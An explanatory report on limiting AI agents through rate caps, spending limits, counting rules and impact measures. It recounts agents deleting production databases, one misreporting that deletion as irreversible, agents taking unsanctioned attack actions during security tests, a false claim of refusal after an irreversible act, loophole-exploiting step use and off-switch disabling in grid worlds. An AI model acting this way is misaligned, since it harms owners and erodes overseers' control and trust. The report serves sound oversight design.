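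The daily limit is off unless the project sets it, and the system checks it only before a run. With a daily limit of 15 million tokens and a per-run limit of 5 million, runs that take place one after another can use almost 20 million in a day, because the last run can start just below the daily limit. The daily limit applies to each user separately, so ten users could together use ten times as much.

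If the run passes these checks, the agent starts work, with a default time limit of 20 minutes. The project can also cap the number of turns, which are rounds in which the model responds and uses tools. GitHub's example sets this cap at 20. The time limit stops an agent that is waiting for a reply that never comes, even though it is using no tokens. The turn limit stops an agent that keeps repeating a short step that uses few tokens. A project also needs the token limit because an agent that reads very large files could use many tokens in only a few turns. The system warns the agent as it approaches the token limit.

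So far, the agent hasn't changed anything in the project, because by default it can only read. When it has chosen its labels and comment, it submits them as requests. A separate job, which has permission to write, carries them out up to a maximum for each type of action. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* gives the defaults as of November 2026. They include:

- one comment
- one new issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or task)
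- five calls to add labels
- ten closed pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code
- an unlimited number of security alerts.

If the project has enabled only comments and labels, the agent can make at most six changes per run, however many turns or tokens it uses. This quota limits outside actions, so the harm inequality for one run should use six as the number of actions. If each user can trigger five runs an hour, one user can cause at most 30 changes an hour, though someone with several accounts can cause more.

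The project can have software scan the requests for leaked passwords or signs that someone has manipulated the agent. It can also require a person's approval after the scan, according to GitHub's FAQ. Unlike a rate cap, this approval lets a reviewer see the changes before any of them take effect. If the reviewer spots the fault, the response time in the inequality is effectively zero.

The system prevents the comment posted by the job from triggering another run, so the agent can't keep replying to itself. An agent can start other workflows only if the project allows it. GitHub's documentation gives different defaults for how many it may start. The FAQ, as of September 2026, gives one, and *Safe Outputs*, as of November, gives three. With a limit of three, the number of workflows could triple at each step. GitHub puts a fixed five-second delay between these starts, which slows the growth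 but doesn't stop it.

A project can raise most of these maximums or give the agent direct write permission. An agent with that permission can make changes without going through the job that counts them, so the limit of six no longer applies.

Some proposed limits rely on the agent to enforce them. *THROTTLE.md* (2026) describes a text file that an agent reads when it starts. In its template, the agent should cut its rate by a quarter at 80 per cent of a limit and by half at 95 per cent, then pause at 100 per cent. Safety checks and replies to people skip the queue, which would keep a capped agent from dropping its own checks. But unless other software enforces the file, it can't be relied on to contain an agent that ignores or misreads instructions. The website that hosts the specification is also up for sale.

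### Hard caps, soft caps and late bills

The providers offer both soft and hard spending caps. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes alerts, which send a notification while requests continue, and hard limits, which make further requests fail. Customers have to turn on the hard limit themselves.

People can easily mistake a soft spending cap for a hard one. In *Project limits not being respected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes deliberately testing the limit by setting a one-dollar budget on a project. The user received a warning email but could still make requests, and later reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits were no longer hard. An agent left running over a weekend under such a cap could spend far more than its budget before anyone read the email.

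Hard caps also let some extra spending through, because the provider needs time to add up the charges. Suppose an agent spends at most $s$ dollars a minute, the provider's figures are $\ell$ minutes behind, and requests already under way when the cap takes effect cost another $F$ dollars. Then

$$\text{overshoot} \;\le\; s\ell + F.$$

According to Google's *Billing*, as of August 2026, its project caps can have a delay of up to around ten minutes. An agent that spends $5 a minute could therefore exceed a $100 cap by $50, and a hundred such agents sharing the cap could exceed it by $5,000. Google also warns that batch jobs and agent sessions may run past the cap, which makes $F$ larger for the kind of work that people leave unattended.

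Google's ten-minute spending limits also reduce the overshoot. If a Tier 1 customer can spend at most $10 in ten minutes, a ten-minute billing delay adds at most $10 to the overshoot, plus the cost of unfinished work. On Tiers 2 and 3, the limit is $200. This works only if Google measures spending for the ten-minute limit faster than it processes the bills.

Another version of the cap, from Google Cloud, covers the Gemini API and a few other services. It uses quick estimates based on list prices, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, as of November 2026, tells customers that they remain responsible for any excess and suggests setting the cap slightly below the most they can afford. Multiplying the maximum spending rate by the delay gives a better margin. A company that can afford $1,000 and whose agents spend up to $20 a minute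 should set the cap at $800 if the delay is ten minutes, and lower still to cover unfinished requests. If staff relied on cost reports with a 24-hour delay instead, an agent using $1 a minute could spend $1,440 before the first charge appeared.

Google Cloud's cap blocks new requests but leaves existing servers and storage running, so anything an agent has already set up may continue to operate and add to the bill. If someone lifts the cap so that work can continue, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount.

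Late billing also makes it hard to tell whether a runaway agent has stopped spending. If the owner deletes every key to the account and the charges keep rising, the provider may still be processing earlier use, or requests may still be getting through. The running total looks the same in both cases, so the owner needs a live count of requests to tell which is happening.

### Agents that buy things

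An agent with a payment card can lose money through purchases as well as through model use. The main limits on purchases apply to a single purchase, a period or a merchant.

Suppose an agent that orders office supplies may spend $50 per purchase, $100 a day with any one merchant and $200 a day in total. If a fake shop tricks the agent, the company loses at most $100 that day, or $200 if several shops do. With only the per-purchase limit, an agent that bought something every minute from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. could spend $45,000.

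A per-merchant limit helps only if the payment system can tell who is being paid, since a fraudster can open several shops under different names. A $200 daily limit that resets at midnight has the boundary problem of a fixed window, because an agent could spend $200 just before midnight and another $200 just after. The system must also deduct each purchase from the limit at approval. If it waits until the merchant collects the money, an agent could place ten orders against the same $200.

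Subscriptions are harder to limit because the agent signs up once and the charges continue. A $10 monthly subscription stays within every limit in the example but costs $120 a year, and stopping the agent doesn't cancel it.

Google's automatic top-up for prepaid accounts, a very simple program that buys credit, can defeat the limit that a prepaid balance sets. The balance normally works as a hard cap, though a small overshoot can leave it negative. With automatic top-up, a customer might set the system to buy another $100 of credit whenever the balance falls below $30. A runaway agent then triggers one purchase after another, each of the correct size and from the correct seller. Google therefore lets customers set a monthly maximum for automatic purchases. Manual purchases don't count towards it.

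Purchase limits fit the harm inequality unusually well when the harm is lost money, because the limit per purchase is also the most that one purchase can lose. They are a poor measure of other harms, since an agent might spend the same twenty dollars on a box of pens or on a stranger's home address.

### Who the limits protect

Most of these limits protect the provider's servers and the customer's budget. They protect other people only when harming them would require a lot of model use. If a fraudulent email costs one cent in model charges, a $500 monthly cap allows 50,000 of them. An agent that needs an hour of expensive reasoning to find each victim would reach the cap after far fewer victims. The cap restrains that agent because its method is expensive, regardless of how much each victim loses.

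Some measures aim to protect outsiders. OpenAI advises developers to limit how much each of their users can do in a day, week or month, and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds the limit. It also recommends caution with automated posting on social media. Developers can ignore this advice. GitHub's limits on comments and new issues protect the people who would have to read the excess, and they work because they count the agent's changes to the project.

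A shared limit can make an accident worse. If a company uses one model to run its agents and another to monitor them, both may draw on the same monthly allowance, and a runaway agent that uses it up also shuts down the monitor. GitHub's *Billing* explains that workflows using Claude send their model charges to the customer's own Anthropic account, so an agent on a programming project can use up an allowance that the company's other software needs. Anthropic lets customers divide an account into workspaces with their own limits. A company can reserve an allowance for the monitor by capping the agents' workspace below the company's total, but the agents can't run in the default workspace, because customers can't set a spending limit there.

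## How language-model agents behave on a limited budget

An agent that follows the threshold rule gives up its least valuable actions first. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested language-model agents under quotas rather than rate caps, measuring how well they manage a fixed number of tool calls, steps or tokens for each task.

### Do agents ration their calls?

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,266 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires persistent web searching. Each agent had separate, equal allowances for search queries and for opening web pages. An agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and was not told its allowance sent almost the same number of queries on average when it was allowed 30 (13.8) as when it was allowed 100 (14.2).

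With 100 queries available, an agent that didn't know its limit left most of them unused and answered only 12.6 per cent of the questions correctly. In one example with a small allowance, it spent its queries on an exhaustive search and failed. An agent can't ration its queries without knowing the limit, so these results mainly show how much it searches by default. An agent that learns of a hard cap only from an error message can't ration either.

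The team then added a display that showed the agent, after every tool response, how much of each allowance it had used and how much remained. They tested it on web questions, customer service and programming. The customer-service agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash to help simulated shoppers, and the programming agents used Gemini 3 Flash to fix bugs in real software. The table includes only search queries for the web questions and all tool calls for the other tasks.

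| Task | Calls allowed | Success without display | Success with display | Average calls used, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 10 | 10.3% | 12.8% | 7.9 → 8.5 |
| Web questions | 100 | 12.6% | 14.6% | 14.2 → not given |
| Customer service | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 → 5.4 |
| Customer service | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% | 6.6 → 6.7 |
| Customer service | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 → 6.8 |
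| Programming | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 → 45.7 |
| Programming | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 → 55.1 |

Agents with the display succeeded more often at every limit and gained most when the limit was tight. The programming agents used almost the same number of calls as before but fixed about 50% more faults. On the web questions, the agent with ten queries opened nearly twice as many pages as before, so it read more of what it found. The smaller differences in customer service may be due to chance, because that test had only 114 tasks, with four attempts at each.

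The display also included advice, such as making three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70 per cent of the budget remained, and a single focused query once less than 30 per cent was left. Liu and colleagues didn't test the numbers without the advice, so they can't say which helped more.

Knowing the budget can also make an agent do more. The same team built a system called BATS, which checks each proposed answer and decides, based on the remaining budget, whether to pursue it or try another approach. With 100 queries allowed, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the web questions from 12.6 to 24.6 per cent. But it keeps making new attempts until an allowance runs out, so it averaged 87 queries instead of 14, which would give a supervisor about six times as many searches to follow.

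### Small models that overspend

Smaller models may need training before they respond to a stated budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested two small versions of the open model Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, where agents run errands by writing programs that operate simulated apps. The agents saw their total and remaining budget after every step, but the researchers let them exceed the budget to see whether they would stop by themselves. With 36 steps allowed, the larger version completed 37 per cent of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19 per cent. When the budget was in tokens, the larger version exceeded it in more than half of its runs.

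Agents trained only to complete tasks used about the same amount of resources whatever budget they saw. Penalties for overspending worked much better, and with them the agents learned to adjust their steps and tokens to the stated budget, including budgets they hadn't seen in training. Their use of API calls changed much less with the budget and depended mainly on how difficult the task was.

Cutting agents off at the limit during training worked fairly poorly, with scores averaging 7.6 percentage points below the best method at each budget. When the researchers instead let a run continue past the limit but gave it no reward, the gap was 3.3 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that agents learn from what happens after they exceed the limit, which a cutoff prevents them from seeing. A hard cap can therefore keep an agent within its budget during training without teaching it to plan for one.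 None of the methods stopped agents from going over budget entirely, so a strict budget still needs software to enforce it.

These results don't contradict Liu's. Liu and colleagues used larger models. They also stopped every agent at its limit, so their experiments show that the display improved the agents' work but not whether the agents would have stopped on their own.

### How success falls as the budget shrinks

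The effect of a tighter budget on an agent's success depends heavily on the task. In Liu's programming test, cutting the allowance from 70 calls to 50 lowered success by more than two-fifths without the display and by about a fifth with it. These agents were already using most of their calls, and a half-finished repair receives no credit. In customer service, where the average task took fewer than seven calls, cutting the allowance from 50 to 30 made no difference to agents without the display.

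Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer 6.3 per cent of the web questions from memory. Without the display, its success rate was 12.6 per cent with an allowance of 100 queries and 10.3 per cent with ten. Searching therefore added 6.3 percentage points with the larger allowance and 4.0 with the smaller, a loss of more than a third.

The difference is clearer on a Chinese version of the test, in an experiment where BATS could stop at its first verified answer. BATS scored 37.4 per cent when it could use each tool up to 200 times and 29.8 per cent when it could use each up to three times. The model scored 27.8 per cent without tools, so the small allowance added two points and the large one nearly ten. Measuring how much a cap restricts an agent therefore requires subtracting what the model achieves without acting.

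A larger budget doesn't always make a failing agent succeed. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents five million tokens to turn a model's abilities into a cheaper, reusable tool, then repeated all 21 runs that had reached the limit, without the cutoff. Some improved substantially, but most agents still produced tools that did worse than the model did on its own.

Agents are also poor at judging how much budget they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents working without a budget constraint, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every turn how much more it would need to finish. The model could also answer that the task was impossible. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on puzzles, web searches, programming and running a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the model underestimated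 what it still needed more often than it overestimated it.

The models also recognised failure late. In runs that failed, they still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The experiment tested the models' estimates, not how they rationed their actions, but an agent that expects to finish soon has little reason to save actions.

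These experiments all measured success and cost, but none measured how much harm the agents did or whether a smaller budget made them easier for a person to supervise. A lower success rate therefore doesn't show that a cap made an agent safer. The programming test, for example, would count an agent as failing whether it broke the software or ran out of calls before changing anything.

### More steps or more thought

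A capped agent may have more time to think about each action, but thinking can't always replace acting. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop and a discussion forum. The agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small model, and could take up to 30 steps, a generous limit since most tasks need about six.

The agent completed 23.8 per cent of the tasks on its own. The researchers then tried three ways of using more computation:

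- When the agent declared that it had finished, they asked it to check again, which often led it to take more steps. Success rose to at least 28 per cent.
- They asked it to think again before each action. Success levelled off at about 26 per cent.
- They had the model propose three, five or seven actions at each step and took the most popular. This required the most computation and helped least.

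The two methods that added thought gained less than three points with a similar amount of computation. Shen and colleagues explain this with the example of booking a hotel. An agent that thinks longer about one hotel learns nothing about the others, whereas another click might reveal a better one.

The advantage of extra steps was small, about three tasks out of 62, and too many checks sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A model that reasons better might also gain more from thinking. Still, the experiment suggests a cap will hurt an agent most when it has to look things up. An operator can reduce this harm by capping only the actions that change something and letting the agent read freely, provided the reading can't leak private information.

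### How one call becomes a thousand requests

An agent can do more with each counted action by writing a program. The program is a macro-action, the software equivalent of AlphaStar's repeat command. For example, if a company allows its agent one tool call, and the tool runs whatever code the agent gives it, that one call can perform many operations.

1. The agent writes a short program that goes through a list of 1,000 customers and changes the address in each customer's record.
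2. It submits the program as a single tool call. The limiter adds one to its count and lets the call through.
3. The program starts. For each customer, it sends a request to the company's database, and the model does nothing while the program runs.
4. The database receives 1,000 requests and changes 1,000 records.
5. The program returns a one-line summary to the agent. The limiter's count is still one.

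The harm inequality holds here only if $h$, the greatest harm one action can do, includes all the harm the whole program can do. If one wrong address costs the company $5 to correct, the single permitted action can cost $5,000. If a faulty loop never ends, only the limits on the program itself bound the damage. At 50 requests a second with a five-minute time limit, the loop could send 15,000 requests.

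Developers let agents write programs because it works well. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) compared agents that acted by writing Python with agents that gave commands as text or in a fixed data format. The agents that wrote code had a success rate up to 20 percentage points higher and took up to 30 per cent fewer actions.

A cap makes macro-actions more attractive. Suppose a task normally takes five actions, but an agent can use ten actions to build a script that does the task in one. With a quota of 50, the agent can complete ten tasks without the script or 40 with it. The script still performs five operations per task, so those 40 tasks involve 200 operations.

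Current models don't always spend a limited budget well. According to *AllocBench* (2026), leading models can divide a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise but not when deciding whether to create a tool. Training a model on the abstract exercise didn't necessarily improve its decisions about tools.

The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained learned to make more API calls per step as their step budget shrank, which was possible because one step could contain a program with any number of calls. In runs that stayed within budget, agents trained with three of the penalty methods averaged about 1.9 calls a step when allowed ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when allowed 32. An agent that used every step would therefore make about 19 calls with the ten-step limit and 50 with the 32-step limit, a drop of about 62 per cent, compared with a 69 per cent drop in the limit itself.

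The shift was modest, and the researchers had encouraged it by advising the agents to combine calls. But an agent trained only to complete tasks received the same advice and still made about one call per step. The penalty for exceeding the budget therefore seems to have led the agents to exploit a loophole in the step count by combining calls.

Combining actions also removes chances to notice a mistake. Lamb and colleagues ran a second test in a simple grid world, where an agent could submit several moves as one turn. One trained agent finished its task in four turns, one of which was a seven-move trip. It saw no results while those seven moves ran. Similarly, an agent that uses a program to change 1,000 customer records can't notice after the third record that it is using the wrong list, unless it wrote the program to check.

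### Where to put the counter

An operator can count model calls, tool calls or the requests that reach an outside system. Macro-actions make these counts differ widely. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example in which a manager asks which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget. The agent has separate tools for listing the team, fetching a person's expenses and looking up the budget for a level of seniority.

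Suppose a model has to find out who on a team has overspent. The team has four levels of seniority, and the expenses system delivers each person's records in three pages, with a separate request for each page. Ordinarily, the model calls one tool, reads the result and then calls the next. With what Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools, adds up the expenses and returns only the names of those who overspent.

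| What the operator counts | One tool at a time | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model runs | 26 | 2 |
| Tool calls the model makes directly | 25 | 1 |
| All calls to the three tools | 25 | 25 |
| Requests reaching the company's systems | 65 | 65 |

The model runs once for each of the 25 tool calls and once more to write its answer, whereas programmatic tool calling needs one run to write the program and one to report the result. Both methods send the company's systems the same 65 requests. In Anthropic's tests on complex research tasks, programmatic tool calling cut average token use by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297. A cap on model use would therefore allow more of these tasks, each making as many outside requests as before.

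To limit the agent's effects on outside systems, a cap must count the requests that reach them. A count of tool calls can miss many of these requests, even if it includes the calls a program makes. If the agent emailed all 20 people through a tool that accepts a list of recipients, it would make one tool call but send 20 emails. In the harm inequality, $N(T)$ should therefore be the number of emails that can be sent in time $T$. The other counts are still useful for limiting costs.

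How a cap counts actions matters as well as where it counts them. The search tool in Liu's experiments accepted several queries in one call, but each query counted against the budget, so the agent gained no extra searches by combining them. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a study of agents with a joint budget for tokens and tool calls, counts only successful tool calls. That may be reasonable in a research experiment, but a cap meant to limit harm has to count failed calls too, because otherwise an agent could try 10,000 wrong passwords without using any of its budget.

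Anthropic's design makes a program's tool calls easy to count. The program pauses whenever it calls a tool, and the customer's software receives the request, labeled as coming from the program. That software can count the requests and refuse any above the limit. But if the program can also connect to the internet directly, its requests can bypass the counter, so the operator has to block that connection or route it through the same limiter.

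## When a single action does great damage

Even a rate cap that counts requests in the right place treats a harmless request and a ruinous one the same. It doesn't account for an action's leverage, which is how much good or harm that one action can do.

Suppose an agent may take 100 actions an hour, and each can lose its owner at most $10. The owner can then lose at most $1,000 an hour. Now suppose one of the permitted actions, such as a transfer from the wrong account, can lose $1 million. If the agent makes that transfer and loses $10 on each of its other 99 actions, the owner loses $1,000,990. Cutting the cap to ten actions an hour lowers the loss to $1,000,090, a saving of less than 0.1%.

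The harm inequality still holds, but $h$, the greatest harm one action can do, is now $1 million. The hourly bound rises from $1,000 to $100 million, and cutting the cap tenfold lowers it only to $10 million. Any cap that allows even one action leaves the bound at $1 million or more.

A lower cap makes random accidents less frequent. If one action in 100,000 is a ruinous mistake, an agent working at 100 actions an hour makes one about every six weeks, and an agent working at ten an hour makes one about every 14 months. But over the same amount of work, both agents make the same number of mistakes on average, unless someone uses the slower agent's extra time to find the fault.

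### One call, nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took a single API call to Railway, which hosted the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

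A cap of one action an hour would have let this call through, and nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. Crane put more of the blame on the surrounding systems than on the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway's API didn't ask for confirmation and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The agent also had access to credentials with broad permissions, so an error in a test environment could affect the live one. Fixing any of these faults would have reduced the damage one call could do.

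The data may have been recoverable. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, though it gives weeks as the expected time for a full reconstruction.

In an earlier case, an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. A single command can delete a database of any size, so a rate cap would probably have made no difference here either.

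Replit's agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. But The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database. According to a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post, Replit recovered the data. The agent's account of the damage was therefore unreliable.

### A few actions over several days

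In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

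Most of the 19 actions were part of a single agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but response time in the harm inequality starts with the first harmful action. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, so the response time could be as long as three days. The nineteen actions averaged about five a day, so a cap of five such actions an hour would probably have blocked few or none. Each may have involved many smaller steps, so a tight cap on every internet request might have slowed the agents, but it would also have slowed the downloads they needed for the exercise.

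Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its tests. One of the models published a software package that ran on 15 systems. A limiter on published packages would have counted only one, so only a cap of zero would have stopped it.

### Where leverage comes from

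Some actions have large effects because nobody can undo them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an agent's action. Someone must have a complete record of the previous state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. If a competitor has already seen the price in a leaked contract, for example, deleting the contract from the website doesn't fully reverse the leak.

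Undoing an action also gets harder as other people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original from a saved copy, which erased the later edit too. A merge that compared all three versions kept the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but someone still had to resolve overlapping edits. So a mistake that is easy to reverse within a minute may be hard to reverse after a day, even if the agent does nothing else in between.

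An agent can also recognise its mistake too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, found cases in which an agent carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused the task.

Other actions have effects that spread by themselves. If an agent releases a program that copies itself and the number of copies doubles every hour, there are 1,024 after ten hours. The limiter has still counted one action, and switching off the agent doesn't stop the copies.

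An action can also give the agent more power to act later. Creating an account or changing a permission may harm nobody at the time, but it can allow thousands of actions that the agent couldn't take before. An agent that can raise its own cap needs only one action to escape it. In the harm inequality, the $h$ for such an action must include all the harm that the new power makes possible.

A single message can do great damage if many people act on it. Suppose an agent sends one email giving 50,000 customers the wrong bank details for their next payment. If one customer in a thousand pays $200 to the wrong account, they lose $10,000 in total. A message to one person can do as much damage if that person decides for many others, as the reviewer in the AISI case was doing for everyone who used the software.

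### Counting something other than actions

An operator can limit the total estimated harm, or weight, of an agent's actions instead of their number, as with the token bucket that used one token for each dollar. Let $W(T)$ be the most weight the limiter allows in a time $T$. If the actual harm from an action is never more than $c$ times its weight, then

$$\text{harm before the stop} \;\le\; c \times W(T).$$

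A limit of $1,000 an hour blocks the million-dollar transfer. A cap on the number of actions could do that only by blocking every other action too. Limits on the size of a single order in financial trading work similarly. But the limit works only if the limiter records the amount correctly. If it records the million-dollar transfer as $10, then $c$ is 100,000 and the bound is back to $100 million.

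The table shows how four counters would record five actions. The last column counts operations that people can't reliably undo.

| Action | Actions | Dollars paid | Records changed | Irreversible operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a stranger $50 | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct 2,000 addresses after saving the old ones | 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Delete a storage volume and its backups | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
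| Email a secret contract to a competitor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give the agent administrator rights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A count of records would have been useful in the Replit case, where the agent deleted more than 2,400. It would also catch a script that changes thousands of addresses in one call. But it would not include the deleted storage volume if the command goes to the hosting company rather than through the database. And a change to one customer's postcode counts the same as a change to the list of administrators.

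Counting irreversible operations covers deleting data and leaking a contract but not granting administrator rights, which someone could revoke. It also counts a $50 payment the same as the loss of a company's data. Because a single irreversible operation can do great damage, even a cap of one an hour is too loose for the worst of them, and the operator needs to require a person's approval for those or ban them.

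### Deciding what people can undo

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes. The lowest is mainly for tools that only read. The next is for actions the agent can fully reverse, and the third is for actions that leave a small, acceptable difference. The highest includes anything that deliberately sends information to outsiders and, by default, any tool the system doesn't recognise.

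People can disagree about how hard a tool's actions are to reverse. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools, his ratings matched the draft list for 75. He rated 67 as harder to reverse than the list did and six as easier. Some differences came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change. He had mostly approved ratings suggested by an AI, and some of the suggestions contained errors, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the list is. But two limiters that counted "irreversible" operations could produce very different totals if they used different ratings.

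The class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Sending an email is riskier after the agent has read private data. Once the agent has read anything, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore assigns the highest class to any tool that can send information out, unless the operator has approved the destination. They applied this rule to recordings of agents under attack and looked at 29 runs where they could link the attack to a particular action. The software would have requested approval for that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that requires approval for anything that writes. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. They didn't rerun the agents, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the rule would have prevented.

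*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a series of steps that would undo each proposed action before the agent takes it. The search uses rules, written by a person, for how the available tools can reverse one another. The software then scores each step from 0 to 1. If the rule for a step has a confidence weight of 0.9 and the step leaves a loss of 0.2, such as a cancellation fee, its score is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.72$. A step that can't reverse an outside effect scores 0.

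A plan for undoing an action gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. An average would be too lenient, because a plan with nine perfect steps and one impossible step would score 0.9 and still fail to undo the action.

Kang and colleagues tested the software in simulated customer service with six models and three types of business. It improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better at airline bookings, but five of the six did worse in retail. The test scored completed tasks and didn't measure prevented harm, so a lower score doesn't mean the software was unsafe. But the lower scores suggest that blocking actions without a good undo plan can also block much of an agent's useful work.

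### Scoring side effects by what remains possible

Researchers have also tried to measure side effects without listing harmful actions in advance. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) score an action by how many situations it puts out of reach. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the original situation would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

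Let $s_t$ be the situation after the action and $s'_t$ the situation if the agent had done nothing. $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from situation $x$ to situation $y$. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible situations, the relative reachability penalty is

$$d = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

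Suppose a room has three vases that the agent can break but can't mend. Ignoring where the agent stands, there are eight possible combinations of broken and intact vases, and at the start it can reach them all. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only the four in which that vase is broken. Compared with leaving all three vases alone, the penalty is 4/8 for breaking one, 6/8 for breaking two and 7/8 for breaking all three.

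The penalty therefore grows more slowly than the damage. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the first still gives a penalty of a half, while breaking the hundredth adds almost nothing, because each broken vase halves the number of combinations still possible. If the designer described the room by the number of intact vases instead of the condition of each, the penalty for breaking the first would be only 1/101. So the same accident can get very different penalties depending on how the designer describes the room.

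The choice of comparison matters too. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with the starting situation in a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it was an irreversible change. When they compared the present with a world where the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

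### Penalising changes in the agent's own abilities

Attainable utility preservation uses the same comparison but measures what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and pursued the goal from then on. Doing nothing is $\varnothing$. The agent then maximises

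$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for its real task and $\lambda$ sets how cautious it should be.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. It can walk straight through a vase for a reward of 1, or around it for 0.95. Walking through the vase would lower the three scores to 0, 8 and 10, a total change of 12 out of 30. Multiplying that fraction by $\lambda = 0.67$ gives a penalty of about 0.27, which leaves a reward of 0.73. Going around would change one score by 1, for a penalty of about 0.02, which leaves 0.93. The robot therefore goes around, even though no one programmed it to protect vases.

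The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent about to be switched off could disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve. This should also discourage actions that grant further powers. An agent that makes itself an administrator could then do better at many other goals, so the action gets a high penalty even though it breaks nothing.

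Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The version that planned ahead avoided all the side effects, including disabling its off-switch, even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. The version of relative reachability they tested failed two of the five tests, one of them by disabling the switch. They expect relative reachability would pass if it used the same comparison as their method and penalized gains, so the results don't show that measuring goals is better than measuring reachable situations.

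### Why impact is hard to estimate outside a grid

Krakovna and colleagues say that their exact method isn't practical in anything more complex than a grid world, because it compares every situation with every other. A database with only 1,000 yes-or-no entries has more than $10^{300}$ possible states. Their method also uses a simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and nobody has a reliable simulator of how 50,000 customers will react to an email.

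"Doing nothing" can also be a poor basis for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it gets no added penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Much the same problem arises when a software agent repairs a failing server, since almost anything it destroys might have been lost anyway.

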